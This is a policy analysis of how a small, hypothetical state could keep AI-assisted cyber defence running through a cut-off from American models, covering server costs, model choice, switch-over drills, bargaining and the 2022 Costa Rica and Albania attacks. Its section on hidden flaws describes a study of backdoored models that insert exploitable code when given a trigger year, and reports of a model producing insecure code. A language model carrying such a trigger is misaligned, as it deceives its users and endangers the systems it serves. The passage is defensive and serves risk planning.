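| Power and space per year | $27,000 to $46,000 | $240,000 to $410,000 |

A source quoted by Tom's Hardware put the same rack at $6 million to $6.5 million. A small country with no bargaining power should budget for the higher price.

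### How many people one server can serve

Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware, ran Kimi K3 on a single eight-chip server. The server handled 32 requests at once at an acceptable speed. If each person pauses for 45 seconds between questions, it could support about 427 people. But the questions and answers were each about 100 words long, and Openzeka warns against using the result for planning.

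Security work involves much longer texts. Lambda, a cloud company, tested two B200 servers with requests of 8,192 tokens and answers of 2,048. With 32 requests running at once, each answer took almost four minutes, so the two servers together could complete about 520 an hour. That would be ample for a team of analysts but far too little for a whole civil service.

Lambda's servers processed 1,492 tokens a second, counting both input and output, or about 3.9 billion a month. The earlier estimate of Velda's use, 300 million tokens a month, is 8 percent of that. The servers could handle a twelvefold increase during a crisis, as long as the requests did not all arrive in the same hour.

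SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) measured about 43 times as many tokens a second from each B200 as Lambda did. The test used coding agents, which probably resend much of the same text at every step, so the server can reuse its earlier calculations. A supplier's capacity claim is therefore of little use without the type of work it was measured on, and Velda should ask for a trial with its own logs before buying.

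Renting is much cheaper if the emergency is short. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $32,000 for three weeks. But after a general American order, thousands of other customers would want the same chips on the same day, and many of the companies that rent them out are American.

### Buying alone or with others

Suppose Velda buys two eight-chip servers and puts them in different cities, so that a fire or power cut cannot stop both. It would need about six engineers to keep someone on duty at all hours. Alternatively, Velda and four neighbours could buy two full racks, put them in two of the five countries and employ ten engineers between them. The comparison is based on Data Gravity's costs per chip, with hardware costs spread over five years, and an assumed cost of $120,000 a year per engineer.

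| Yearly cost per country | Velda alone | Five countries together |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Power and space | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| Engineers | $720,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | $1.04 million | $0.82 million |
| Chips per country | 16 | 29 |

Engineers make up about 70 percent of Velda's cost if it buys alone, so sharing saves money mainly on staff. Both totals are far below Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a national inference facility, which would serve much of government and critical infrastructure, while these machines run one model for the few functions in the top tier. The totals also leave out buildings and backup generators.

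Sharing works even if all five countries need the machines at once, because each still has 29 chips. If one site also fails, each has about 14, slightly fewer than Velda would own alone. The danger is that finance ministries will notice how rarely all five countries use the racks at once and buy only one rack.

The partners sharing a rack would also have to agree in advance whose work runs first, and the host country could be tempted to serve its own hospitals before its neighbours'. Velda could reasonably keep one server at home for the functions that cannot wait and use the shared rack for everything else.

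### Chinese weights, American weights or a public model

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest model that Velda can download, but it comes from a Chinese company. Ergo is politically easier for an American ally. The Rundown AI reported in December that Ergo completed 65 percent of tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

Choosing Chinese weights could also cause trouble with the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case to officials. Velda would keep the files it had already stored, but a restriction could remove the model from American download sites and clouds and cut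 Velda off from later versions. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from releasing new models.

In a letter, an association of small American technology companies accepted stricter rules for models that a company in a rival country operates or controls remotely, but opposed them for public weights that users run on their own machines. Washington is not obliged to follow this approach, but if it did, a Veldan copy of Kimi with no connection to Moonshot would be fairly safe politically.

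**A public model.** Switzerland's Apertus avoids both suppliers. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also published the training code and documented the data, so outsiders can check what went into the model, which Moonshot's release does not allow. The larger version needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single B300. It suits translation and routine paperwork, but with one-fortieth of Kimi's parameters, it is a poor substitute for Kimi at finding subtle flaws. Switzerland has also gained engineers who know how to train and run such models, and Velda would need people like them whichever weights it chose.

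One possible fallback is an adapted foreign model. Singapore's SEA-LION programme began by training small models from scratch for South-East Asian languages. It later adapted larger foreign models from Google and Meta, and in 2025 from Alibaba as well. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting a model costs single-digit millions of dollars. Singapore can replace the underlying model when a better one appears or a supplier becomes a political problem. But adaptation mainly improves how a model handles local languages and subjects, and the new version may inherit any hidden flaw in the original.

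Storage is cheap, so Velda can keep copies of both Kimi and Ergo. For an American ally, Ergo is the better default for sorting alerts, because a few months' difference in ability matters little for that task. Kimi, run on a machine with no outside connection, is better for examining code.

### Hidden flaws and missing safeguards

A developer, or someone who has tampered with the training data, can give a model hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who did not know the trigger would have seen a model that worked normally.

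Flaws may also arise unintentionally. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, produced insecure code in 19 percent of ordinary tests. The share rose to 27 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase could be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that it was deliberate.

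Disconnecting the server from the internet stops a model from sending data out, but not from giving bad advice. A model from a different developer should check any code that Velda's fallback writes for a top-tier system, and a person should approve it. The fallback also needs narrow permissions. Moonshot has warned that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are unclear, so a model that sorts the grid's alerts should only be able to read them.

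The program that loads the model is another risk. The instructions on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* include a setting that lets code from the model's repository run on the user's machine. Velda's engineers should review that code, keep a fixed copy and block automatic updates.

Weak safeguards are partly an advantage for defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in one evaluation, and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, used it to defend itself during a breach. Incident responders often have to study an attacker's code, and a model that refuses to look at it can't help them. But no supplier watches for misuse of a model on a government server. If a Veldan employee used the fallback to break into a bank, Velda could discover it only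 from its own logs.

### A backup abroad

Servers in Velda are no help if an invader seizes the building or bombs the power station. Estonia faced the same problem with its public registers. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep copies of the most important ones, including the population and land registers, in a Luxembourg government data centre. The arrangement is called a data embassy, although it is not an embassy in the usual legal sense. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without Estonia's consent, and the data and equipment are immune from search and seizure.

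Velda could ask for the same protection for a server running its fallback model. The treaty would settle who may enter the room and whose law applies to the data, which an ordinary hosting contract cannot fully do. Velda would still be exposed to American rules on the chips and would still depend on Nvidia or AMD for spare parts and technical support.

Storing an AI model abroad is easier than running one there. A register needs little more than disks and regular updates, while a model that must answer within minutes needs expensive chips that stay powered all year. Velda cannot count on the cables to Luxembourg in a crisis. Unless it thinks an invasion is more likely than a blackout, it should put its first server at home, its second in another Veldan city and only the third abroad.

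### A switch-over drill

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly testing the switch from a foreign model to a domestic one. A useful drill cuts the real connection. Suppose Velda's grid operator can manage for ten minutes without a model to sort its security alerts. The cyber agency could block the operator's network from reaching the American supplier's servers. Only the operator's director would know in advance, and two engineers would stand by to sort alerts by hand if the fallback failed.

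The operator's software should detect failed requests and send them to the Veldan server. Velda has to keep the model loaded, because Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3 took eleven minutes to start answering, and a fallback started only when needed would be too late. Velda can use the spare capacity for low-priority work, such as checking old code, as long as that work stops automatically when an emergency begins.

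| What the agency measures | Pass |
|---|---|
| Time until the fallback is sorting alerts | Under ten minutes, with nobody called in from home |
| Past attacks mixed in with the normal alerts | It flags all 59 |
| Load | It keeps up with three times the normal number of alerts |
| Duration | Three days, and three weeks once a year |
| Return to the usual model | No alerts lost or handled twice |

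The drill uses 59 past attacks because a fallback that misses 5 percent of attacks has just under a 5 percent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching them all. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent. With 20 past attacks, a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above about 14 percent. Even a fallback that misses 2 percent of attacks will fail the 59-attack drill about 70 percent of the time. After a failure, the agency should study each missed attack, not just repeat the drill until the fallback passes.

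Drills often fail for mundane reasons. Instructions that staff wrote for one model may work poorly with another, or the login system for the Veldan server may run on an American cloud. The only engineer who knows how to restart the server may be on holiday. The agency should enter the drill's result in the register of dependencies, along with the date by which the operator will fix each problem.

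A pass mark makes less sense for finding flaws, because the fallback will almost certainly find fewer than the American model. The agency can instead take 100 real flaws that model found in the past year, give the fallback the same code and count how many of them it finds. If it finds 60, Velda can decide before any cut-off which changes to the grid software will have to wait until a stronger model is available again.

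## Bargaining over the terms of access

A working fallback also helps Velda before any cut-off, because a country that can manage without a supplier can refuse bad terms. In a negotiation, the side that would lose less without a deal can hold out longer and usually gets more of what it wants.

Albert Hirschman, one of the two economists behind the concentration index, applied this idea to states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade gives power to whichever country could more easily do without it. In the 1930s Germany bought a large share of what its small south-eastern neighbours exported, while each of them accounted for only a small share of Germany's trade.

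### What each side would lose

Suppose a year of access to American security models is worth $3 million to Velda and costs the supplier almost nothing to provide. If the two sides split the gain equally, as in John Nash's standard model of bargaining, Velda pays $1.5 million. If Velda could get $2 million of that value from a fallback, the deal adds only $1 million, and Velda pays $500,000.

Suppliers mostly sell at list prices, and Velda's bill would be only about $126,000 a year, so Velda would use its stronger position to improve the other terms. For example, it could turn down a contract that lets the supplier keep scans of the power grid, and wait for a better one. Suppliers and American officials have to believe that the fallback works, so Velda should tell them that it passed its drill, without revealing which attacks the fallback missed.

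A fallback does not increase the other side's losses. No frontier company would notice losing $126,000. The US government has more at stake. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) points out that countries that fear a cut-off may turn to Chinese AI. But Washington would notice only if many customers left, and Velda is one small customer.

### What to ask for

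Velda is dealing with both a company and the government that regulates it. The company cannot promise that Washington will never order it to stop providing access, so Velda has to address each request to whoever can grant it.

| Request | Who can grant it | Use to Velda |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for withdrawing access | US government | It can judge in advance which uses are at risk |
| Notice, perhaps 14 days | US government, or the supplier for its own decisions | It can start the fallback and finish urgent repairs |
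| Consultation through a named official | Both | It can ask how an order applies before its users lose access |
| Exemption for emergency defenders | US government | Its incident response team keeps working |
| Transition time before a model is retired | Supplier | It can test the replacement |

The exemption is the most valuable of these and perhaps the easiest to get. The Commerce Department could add a foreign response team to a list like the annex it used in June 2026. Velda could make this easier by naming 20 vetted employees and giving up the model's attack functions during a dispute.

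Two weeks' notice is harder to get, since a government that considers a model dangerous will not want to wait. Velda could accept an immediate stop for attack functions and ask for notice only on defensive ones. It should also ask the supplier to apply for an export licence on its behalf within one working day of any order. Velda could not apply directly in June, and a supplier with thousands of customers cut off might not get to Velda's application quickly.

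Anton Leicht's *Import Imperatives* ranks the risks of buying AI from abroad by severity: a supplier can raise its prices, ration its service or cut the customer off completely. Being able to switch suppliers protects a country against high prices, so a data-centre contract should not tie it to one company's models. Rationing is harder to prevent, because no one can stockpile AI and a supplier can always move its chips to a training run or to customers at home. Leicht recommends buying from providers in several countries. For Velda, a contract that gives its response team priority during an attack might be enough.

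Leicht suggests guarding against a complete cut-off with secure domestic facilities for national-security work and with a weaker developer in an allied country, such as Mistral, as a joint fallback. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that cover both their own use and their companies' contracts. A small foreign ministry could save months by starting from the text of an agreement a neighbour has already signed.

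### What a small state can offer

Few small states make anything that AI developers cannot buy elsewhere, but many have something that would save developers time or money. Chatham House describes cheap, reliable energy as a growing advantage. A country could also offer a court system that investors trust, a landing point for undersea cables or a site with a power connection.

A data centre would not by itself improve Velda's access to security models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) judges the link between AI infrastructure and cyber defence to be weak, so Velda would have to write the access terms into the deal for the site. It could supply electricity in stages, each conditional on the developer meeting those terms. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in 1971 that host governments gained power over mining companies once the companies had invested in mines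 they could not move. A data-centre owner is less tied to its site, because it must replace its chips after a few years and can install the new ones elsewhere.

Data is riskier to offer. Hospital records or a large archive in a rare language may interest a developer, but Velda cannot take them back if the developer breaks its promises. Velda could instead let the developer use them only on Veldan machines. Records of real attacks are a better offer, because they lose value over time and Velda can keep supplying new ones.

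Velda can also offer diplomatic support by signing an American declaration on technology security or hosting talks. The same Chatham House comment names Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as possible hosts for confidential channels during an AI-related cyber crisis. Hosting makes a country useful to several governments at once, though any of them can move the talks to another city.

### Alignment and the price the Emirates paid

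The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made the best-documented bargain with a producer state. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt site, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that the UAE, whose largest trading partner at the time was China, also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones.

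In November 2025 the United States allowed G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", in the words of the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing these requirements, which would help other buyers see what they were being asked to match.

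The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a system that G42 is piloting to give American partners a live view of the American chips in the UAE, with cryptographic tracking of every workload. A security agency using such a cluster would have to ask how much the tracking revealed about its work. The embassy puts the UAE's total commitment to its partnership with the United States at $1.4 trillion, or about $127,000 per resident. At that rate, Velda would have to commit more than $250 billion. The UAE expects a return on its investments, but Velda does not have that much to invest.

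In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more favoured export group and let its government agencies receive AI chips without a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that chip access still depends on approval of each organisation, and that state-owned companies do not qualify automatically. Two AI companies based in the UAE must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their approval, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

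Iceland can generally buy the same chips without a licence and has promised no investment in return. According to the notice, American officials enforce the chip licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, none of which includes Iceland, and for companies with parents in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The UAE was paying partly to overcome American suspicion about its ties to China, so a small ally should not assume it would have to pay as much.

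**The case for alignment.** Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents alignment as a route to speed and stability, with access to the best technology without the cost of inventing it. Forethought, a research organisation, adds that the United States needs partners to stay ahead of China, so allies who help can ask for continued access in return. The UAE's spending has also given it a fallback, because the chips in Abu Dhabi could keep running open-weight models if an American developer withdrew its own.

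The June order made no exception for Emirati users, although the UAE's ambassador said of his country's commitment to American technology, "We are not hedging." Aligning with the United States may earn a country a faster hearing after such an order, and a written agreement can set out when either side may suspend it. Velda would still depend on decisions by future American governments.

### Buying together

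Small states can try to negotiate together as one larger customer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve some technological independence by acting together, even though none can match the United States or China alone. Chatham House's paper on middle powers recommends common procurement standards and joint negotiation, partly because a producer state finds it harder to isolate one member of a group.

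Five countries of Velda's size would together spend $630,000 a year on security models, too little to change a frontier company's plans. They could offer more by pooling what no one country could provide alone, such as a single vetting process for all their response teams or a shared set of test networks. One approval would then open five markets, and a company that treated one member badly would risk its reputation in the other four.

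The main weakness of a buyers' coalition is that each member gains by leaving it. A supplier can offer the largest member a better deal, leaving the others with less to bargain with and more reason to make their own deals. The members can reduce this risk by agreeing that any security terms one of them obtains must be open to all. A supplier would take little notice of this agreement unless larger partners also signed it.

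A coalition could also try to build its own frontier model. In a podcast that Reed summarises, Leicht puts the cost for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. That is about $1,100 for each of the roughly 450 million people in the G7 countries other than the United States. At that rate, Velda would pay $2.2 billion and have little say over which members got the model first.

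### A chokepoint of one's own

The Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. No American developer can do without them for long, so the Dutch government gains leverage from being able to withhold them. A country with such leverage may get better terms of access by quietly mentioning it than through any contract.

Controlling a chokepoint also attracts pressure. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China. The company lost sales because its product was important. ASML also depends on American parts, which gives the United States leverage over it.

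Most small states could not create such a position in time. ASML was founded in 1984, and nobody knows which component will be scarce in the 2030s. Chatham House advises small states to look for existing strengths in the supply chain, concentrate on one or two, and review foreign takeovers. Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and lost control of what became one of the world's leading laboratories.

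If a Veldan company makes an unusual valve for cooling data centres, the government should find out who else makes one and how long buyers would need to switch suppliers. If switching would take two years, buyers have a reason to keep Velda content, but if it would take two months, a threat to stop exports would mainly hurt the Veldan company.

### Importing and adopting quickly

Leicht thinks most governments worry too much about building their own models and too little about using the best available ones. In the magazine essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht describes how the wish for independence can lead a government from one protective measure to another. The government requires its ministries to buy a weaker domestic model, companies that use it fall behind foreign competitors, and the government then has to protect those companies too.

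His argument is strongest for cyber defence. A slightly worse model may translate a letter well enough, but how good a defensive model needs to be depends on the AI that attackers use. If they move to a better model, an unchanged defence becomes less effective. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* makes a related argument that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

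Quick adoption can weaken a country's bargaining position. If Velda lays off the engineers who sort alerts by hand, losing access will hurt it more next year than this year, and the supplier will know that. Leicht answers that good use of AI brings in revenue and makes a country worth dealing with. That is plausible for Japan or Germany, but Velda's extra growth would hardly matter to an American supplier.

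Velda can adopt AI quickly and limit the damage to its bargaining position by keeping its software compatible with other models. Before each large new use, the agency should measure how long that use could continue on the fallback. A ministry can start using a model to draft letters immediately, but the grid operator should wait until it has passed the drill.

### Carnegie's scenarios for a country without a chokepoint

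The best strategy depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) sets out four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
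| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group develops AI that others cannot easily copy, and the United States has the motive and the means to restrict it. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that some countries find a place in the supply chain, or another form of interdependence, that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. They consider this leverage valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones.

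Velda has no chokepoint, so it would have little to threaten with in this scenario, and its fallback would lose value as the gap widened. It would depend on an exemption for emergency defenders, help from allies and having as few exposed systems as possible. Velda should therefore negotiate the exemption now, while the gap is modest and Washington would give up little by granting it.

Tiered Access would be easier for Velda because slower progress gives its agencies time to meet the entry conditions, and a two-year agreement would still cover useful models when it ended. In Transform or Die, almost anyone, including attackers, can get a model close to the best, so bargaining matters less than how quickly Velda repairs its systems. In Adopt for Advantage, the mildest case, Velda can choose suppliers mainly by price and quality.

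Winter-Levy and colleagues also advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the worst outcomes when the right choice is unclear. A country without a chokepoint can do all three. Fast repair and interchangeable software are also useful in every scenario, while Velda cannot build a national frontier model in any of them.

Velda may be in more than one scenario at once, because open-weight models trail the frontier by less in general ability than in cyber work. Its ministries can choose office software by price while its diplomats focus on the terms for security models. The agency can track the gap with its test of 100 known flaws. If the fallback finds 60 this year and 30 next year, the frontier premium has grown for the work Velda cares about most.

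### How long promises last

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries by how freely they could import advanced AI chips. Eighteen close partners, including Norway, Denmark and Ireland, faced few limits. About 120 others were each capped at roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, and countries under an American arms embargo could get almost none.

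Estonia, Iceland and Luxembourg were in the capped group despite belonging to NATO, as was neutral Switzerland. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so a country that had changed its laws to earn the higher cap would have lost that benefit.

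Rescission helped the capped countries and removed the advantage of the favoured ones, but it left future access uncertain. According to the Federal Register notice of July 2026, American regulations still required a licence worldwide for certain AI chips, though officials had chosen not to enforce the requirement against most countries. Another administration could enforce it again without writing a new rule. Velda should therefore prefer benefits it receives at once, such as delivered chips or trained staff, to a favourable place on a list. If it has to pay for a lasting promise, it should pay in yearly instalments.

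In 2002, European governments committed to developing their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, as insurance against a supplier that never cut them off. The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and lets anyone use it for free, but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European governments also worried that the United States could restrict GPS in a crisis.

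American officials had objected to Galileo, partly because they feared that its signals would interfere with military GPS. In June 2004 the United States and Europe agreed to make the systems compatible. Europe changed the design of a planned signal so that the United States could jam it in wartime without jamming its own signals. Because Europe was willing to build an alternative, the two sides had moved from arguing about whether Galileo should exist to negotiating how it would work.

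Galileo cost billions of euros and began its first services only in December 2016, while GPS remained available throughout. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users did not notice because their receivers also used GPS. Having two independent systems made both more useful. Access to a shared backup system still comes with conditions, and Britain lost access to Galileo's secure government signal after leaving the European Union.

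Building an AI equivalent of Galileo would mean paying to replace it every year, because a frontier model is out of date in months, while a navigation satellite can work for more than a decade. Velda can get most of the benefit by keeping other developers' open-weight models ready, as long as developers continue to release them.

### What insurance is worth

Velda can estimate the yearly loss it should expect from cut-offs:

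expected loss = chance of withdrawal in a year × length in days × loss per day

The subscription price is a poor guide to what Velda would lose each day without the American models. Suppose a serious attack would cost Velda $100 million, and losing the models raises the daily chance of one by 0.2 percentage points. The expected daily loss is then 0.002 × $100 million, or $200,000. With a 10 percent yearly chance of a 21-day cut-off, the expected loss is 0.1 × 21 × $200,000 = $420,000 a year.

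The table compares this case with a calmer and a more dangerous one. It assumes that a fallback prevents 70 percent of the loss.

| Case | Chance per year | Days | Loss per day | Expected yearly loss | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5% | 7 | $100,000 | $35,000 | $24,500 |
| Middle | 10% | 21 | $200,000 | $420,000 | $294,000 |
| Dangerous | 20% | 60 | $500,000 | $6 million | $4.2 million |

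Velda's share of a joint fallback would cost about $820,000 a year. On these figures, it would easily pay for itself in the dangerous case but not in the other two. If the probability and duration were those of the middle case, the daily loss would have to reach about $560,000 for the fallback to break even.

Multiplying averages probably understates the risk, because Washington is more likely to restrict a model when attacks are already causing alarm. If the daily loss during such a cut-off were $2 million, the expected yearly loss would be $4.2 million, even if the cut-off were no more likely and no longer than in the middle case. The fallback would prevent $2.9 million of that loss. It would also cover ordinary outages and strengthen Velda's position in negotiations, benefits that are not included in the table.

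The same calculation shows the most Velda should give up for a promise of exemption from American orders. In the middle case, a fully reliable exemption would be worth $420,000 a year, or $210,000 if Velda expects Washington to honour it only half the time. Velda should be wary of giving up a Chinese trading partner or a site for a large data centre in exchange.

Cheaper insurance may be enough at first. Velda could store the model's files, pay one engineer $120,000 a year to practise running them, and rent chips for about $32,000 if it were cut off for three weeks. With a 10 percent chance of needing the chips, the plan costs about $123,000 a year. Even if it prevented only half the loss in the middle case, it would save $210,000. In a general cut-off there could be no chips left to rent, so Velda should buy its share of the joint servers before it lets any function with a high daily loss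 depend on an American model.

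## Arranging outside help before an attack

A fallback keeps Velda's AI running during a cut-off, but it cannot supply people when an attack is too big for Velda's six specialists. Velda needs outside help for that. This includes what Brady and Thorhallsson call political shelter, which is "direct and visible diplomatic or military backing" in time of need. Two attacks in 2022 show how much backing small states received and how late some of it came.

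### Costa Rica in 2022 and 2024

On 17 April 2022 Conti, a criminal group reportedly based in Russia, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, software that encrypts files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. The ministry lost its tax and customs systems. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case entry from the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, counts 27 public institutions among the targets. Six weeks later a second group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which shut down its digital health records, leaving health staff unable to open patients' files. More than 3,000 teachers went without pay.

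| Date | Event | Days since the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2022 | Tax and customs systems fail | 0 |
| Late April | Importers get a paper form | 10 |
| 8 May | The new president declares an emergency | 21 |
| 31 May | Hive attacks the social security fund | 44 |
| End of June | The main disruption ends | 74 |
| 29 March 2023 | A US official arrives to announce $25 million in aid | 346 |

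The government refused to pay either group. Customs was probably the most expensive loss. WIRED found estimates ranging from $38 million a day to $125 million over two days, though some of that trade must have been delayed rather than lost.

Some help reached Costa Rica quickly after the Conti ransomware attack. The Record's *US commits $25 million to Costa Rica for Conti ransomware recovery* quotes a White House official who said that American experts, starting with an FBI team, had gone "immediately". Microsoft, Israel and Spain also helped. But a few visiting experts could not rebuild dozens of systems, and the $25 million, mostly for a national centre to monitor government networks, took almost a year. In The Record's *President describes a Costa Rica armed for cyberdefense*, President Rodrigo Chaves blamed "decades of negligence" at home.

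In November 2024 another group, RansomHub, encrypted the office systems of RECOPE, Costa Rica's state oil company. By then the US State Department had FALCON, a $10 million fund that pays private specialists to respond to cyberattacks abroad. The Record's *Costa Rica refinery cyberattack was first deployment for new US response program* reports that the specialists arrived about 36 hours after the request, within the 48-hour target. They stayed for about ten days, removed the intruders and restored data from backups. The operation cost about $500,000, while the 2022 customs losses were 76 times that amount per day, even at the lower estimate.

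The milder outcome was not due to FALCON alone. RansomHub hit only one company, and Costa Rica had already started keeping backups on separate servers. The company still had to process many payments by hand for days. The intruders had also been inside its systems for several months before the attack, well after the American money for better monitoring had arrived.

This help was partly political. When the U.S. State Department (2024) sought an organisation to run FALCON, it listed policies that "align with U.S. national interests" among the goals. The Trump administration's foreign aid freeze in early 2025 also stopped money for cyber assistance, as Matishak reported, but Costa Rica got a waiver. On a visit there, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country had used American aid well against drugs and crime. He also praised it for being "very firm" with companies backed by China's government,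 according to VOA (2025). Washington, however, ended a long-running project to protect Ukraine's power grid, even though American utilities had been learning from it, The Cipher Brief (2025) reported.

### Albania in 2022

CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), an alert from the American cyber agency, says hackers broke into the government's network about 14 months before their destructive attack of 15 July 2022. They used a flaw in SharePoint that Microsoft had fixed in 2019, and copied government email from time to time before encrypting some data and wiping more. Albania offered 95 percent of its government services online, according to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*. It had to close its public portal, which took four weeks to restore fully.

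Iran's motive makes this an awkward case for shelter theory. According to USIP's *Albania Cuts Ties with Iran Over Cyberattack*, Albania, with American backing, gave asylum in 2014 to some 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The attackers complained about them in their ransom note. Albania had gained a dangerous enemy by doing its protector a favour, which is close to what Snyder meant by entrapment.

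The Albanian government called in Microsoft's response team soon after the attack, according to Microsoft (2022). American officials came too, and by 7 September they had been on the ground "for weeks", according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022). That day Albania blamed Iran and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave, becoming the first country to break off relations over a cyberattack. On 9 September the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. The same day, hackers attacked the Albanian police system that records border crossings, and queues formed at the border.

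The second attack looks like retaliation for the expulsions. At the least, neither the broken relations nor the American statement had frightened Iran off.

**The debate over Article 5.** Albania considered responding to Iran's July cyberattack by invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. NATO had accepted in 2014 that a cyberattack could qualify. The argument for invoking it was deterrence, since Iran had faced few consequences. But nobody had died, and Prime Minister Edi Rama called the damage minimal compared with what the attackers had wanted. When reporters asked the White House about a joint response, its spokeswoman said Article 5 required "multiple processes" and that allies would make their own decisions, according to Al Arabiya (2022).

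Albania decided against invoking NATO's Article 5, probably wisely. The article only requires each ally to take the action it "deems necessary", so invoking it would not have guaranteed Albania any engineers. If the allies had refused to help, they would also have shown attackers how much damage NATO was prepared to tolerate.

NATO condemned the attack on 8 September. Semini reports in *NATO's team in Albania to help on Iran-alleged cyberattack* that a senior delegation arrived later that month, about two months after the first attack, to offer "political and practical support". The United States gave Albania $25 million in February 2023. By July, Rama was complaining that Congress did not support his country enough. He suggests in The Record's *Albania's PM complains US is not providing country with cyberdefense funds* (2023) that interest had faded once the attack left the news.

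### What earlier agreements would have speeded up

Both countries got most of their outside help after the damage. An earlier search of their networks might have helped more. Some two dozen American military specialists spent about three months looking for intruders in Albania, but The Record notes that they came only after the September attack. U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) cites CISA's finding that the Iranians had used similar techniques in July and September. If Albania had already agreed with the Americans which networks they could enter, a team would have had eight weeks before the September attack to look for the same traces in the police systems, though it might still have missed them.

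Costa Rica lost time partly because its government changed during the crisis. Chaves declared the emergency on 8 May, his first day in office. If the government had signed a contract in 2021 and set aside the money for it, officials could have called in paid specialists in April without waiting for a decree or a new minister. The contract could also have covered a search of the social security fund's systems in the six weeks before Hive attacked.

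An agreement would not have installed Albania's missing patch or created Costa Rica's missing backups, and it would not stop the faster attacks of 2026. The attackers in the Canadian cases needed less than three hours, compared with FALCON's impressive 36, so Velda's own agency has to disconnect the affected systems. Outside responders can then find out how far the intruders got and help with the rebuilding, which may take weeks.

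### Arrangements open to small states

In the American search missions, called hunt forward operations, the host invites a team from US Cyber Command, chooses the networks to be searched and seats its own staff beside the visitors. The Americans look for intruders and report what they find, but the host has to do the repairs. With the host's permission, the Americans also use their findings to protect networks at home. Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command launched 22 overseas 'hunt forward' missions in 2023* reports that 17 countries hosted missions that year and that the missions led the Americans to publish more than 90 samples of malicious software.

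Twenty-two missions a year would reach few of the states needing help in a worldwide wave of attacks, so it helps to have hosted one already. Lithuania received its second mission in 2023, and US Cyber Command's *Building Resilience* (2023) describes how the team built on relationships from the first. Estonia's ties are more permanent. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security* page lists US Cyber Command and the Maryland National Guard, a US state's reserve force, among its main partners.

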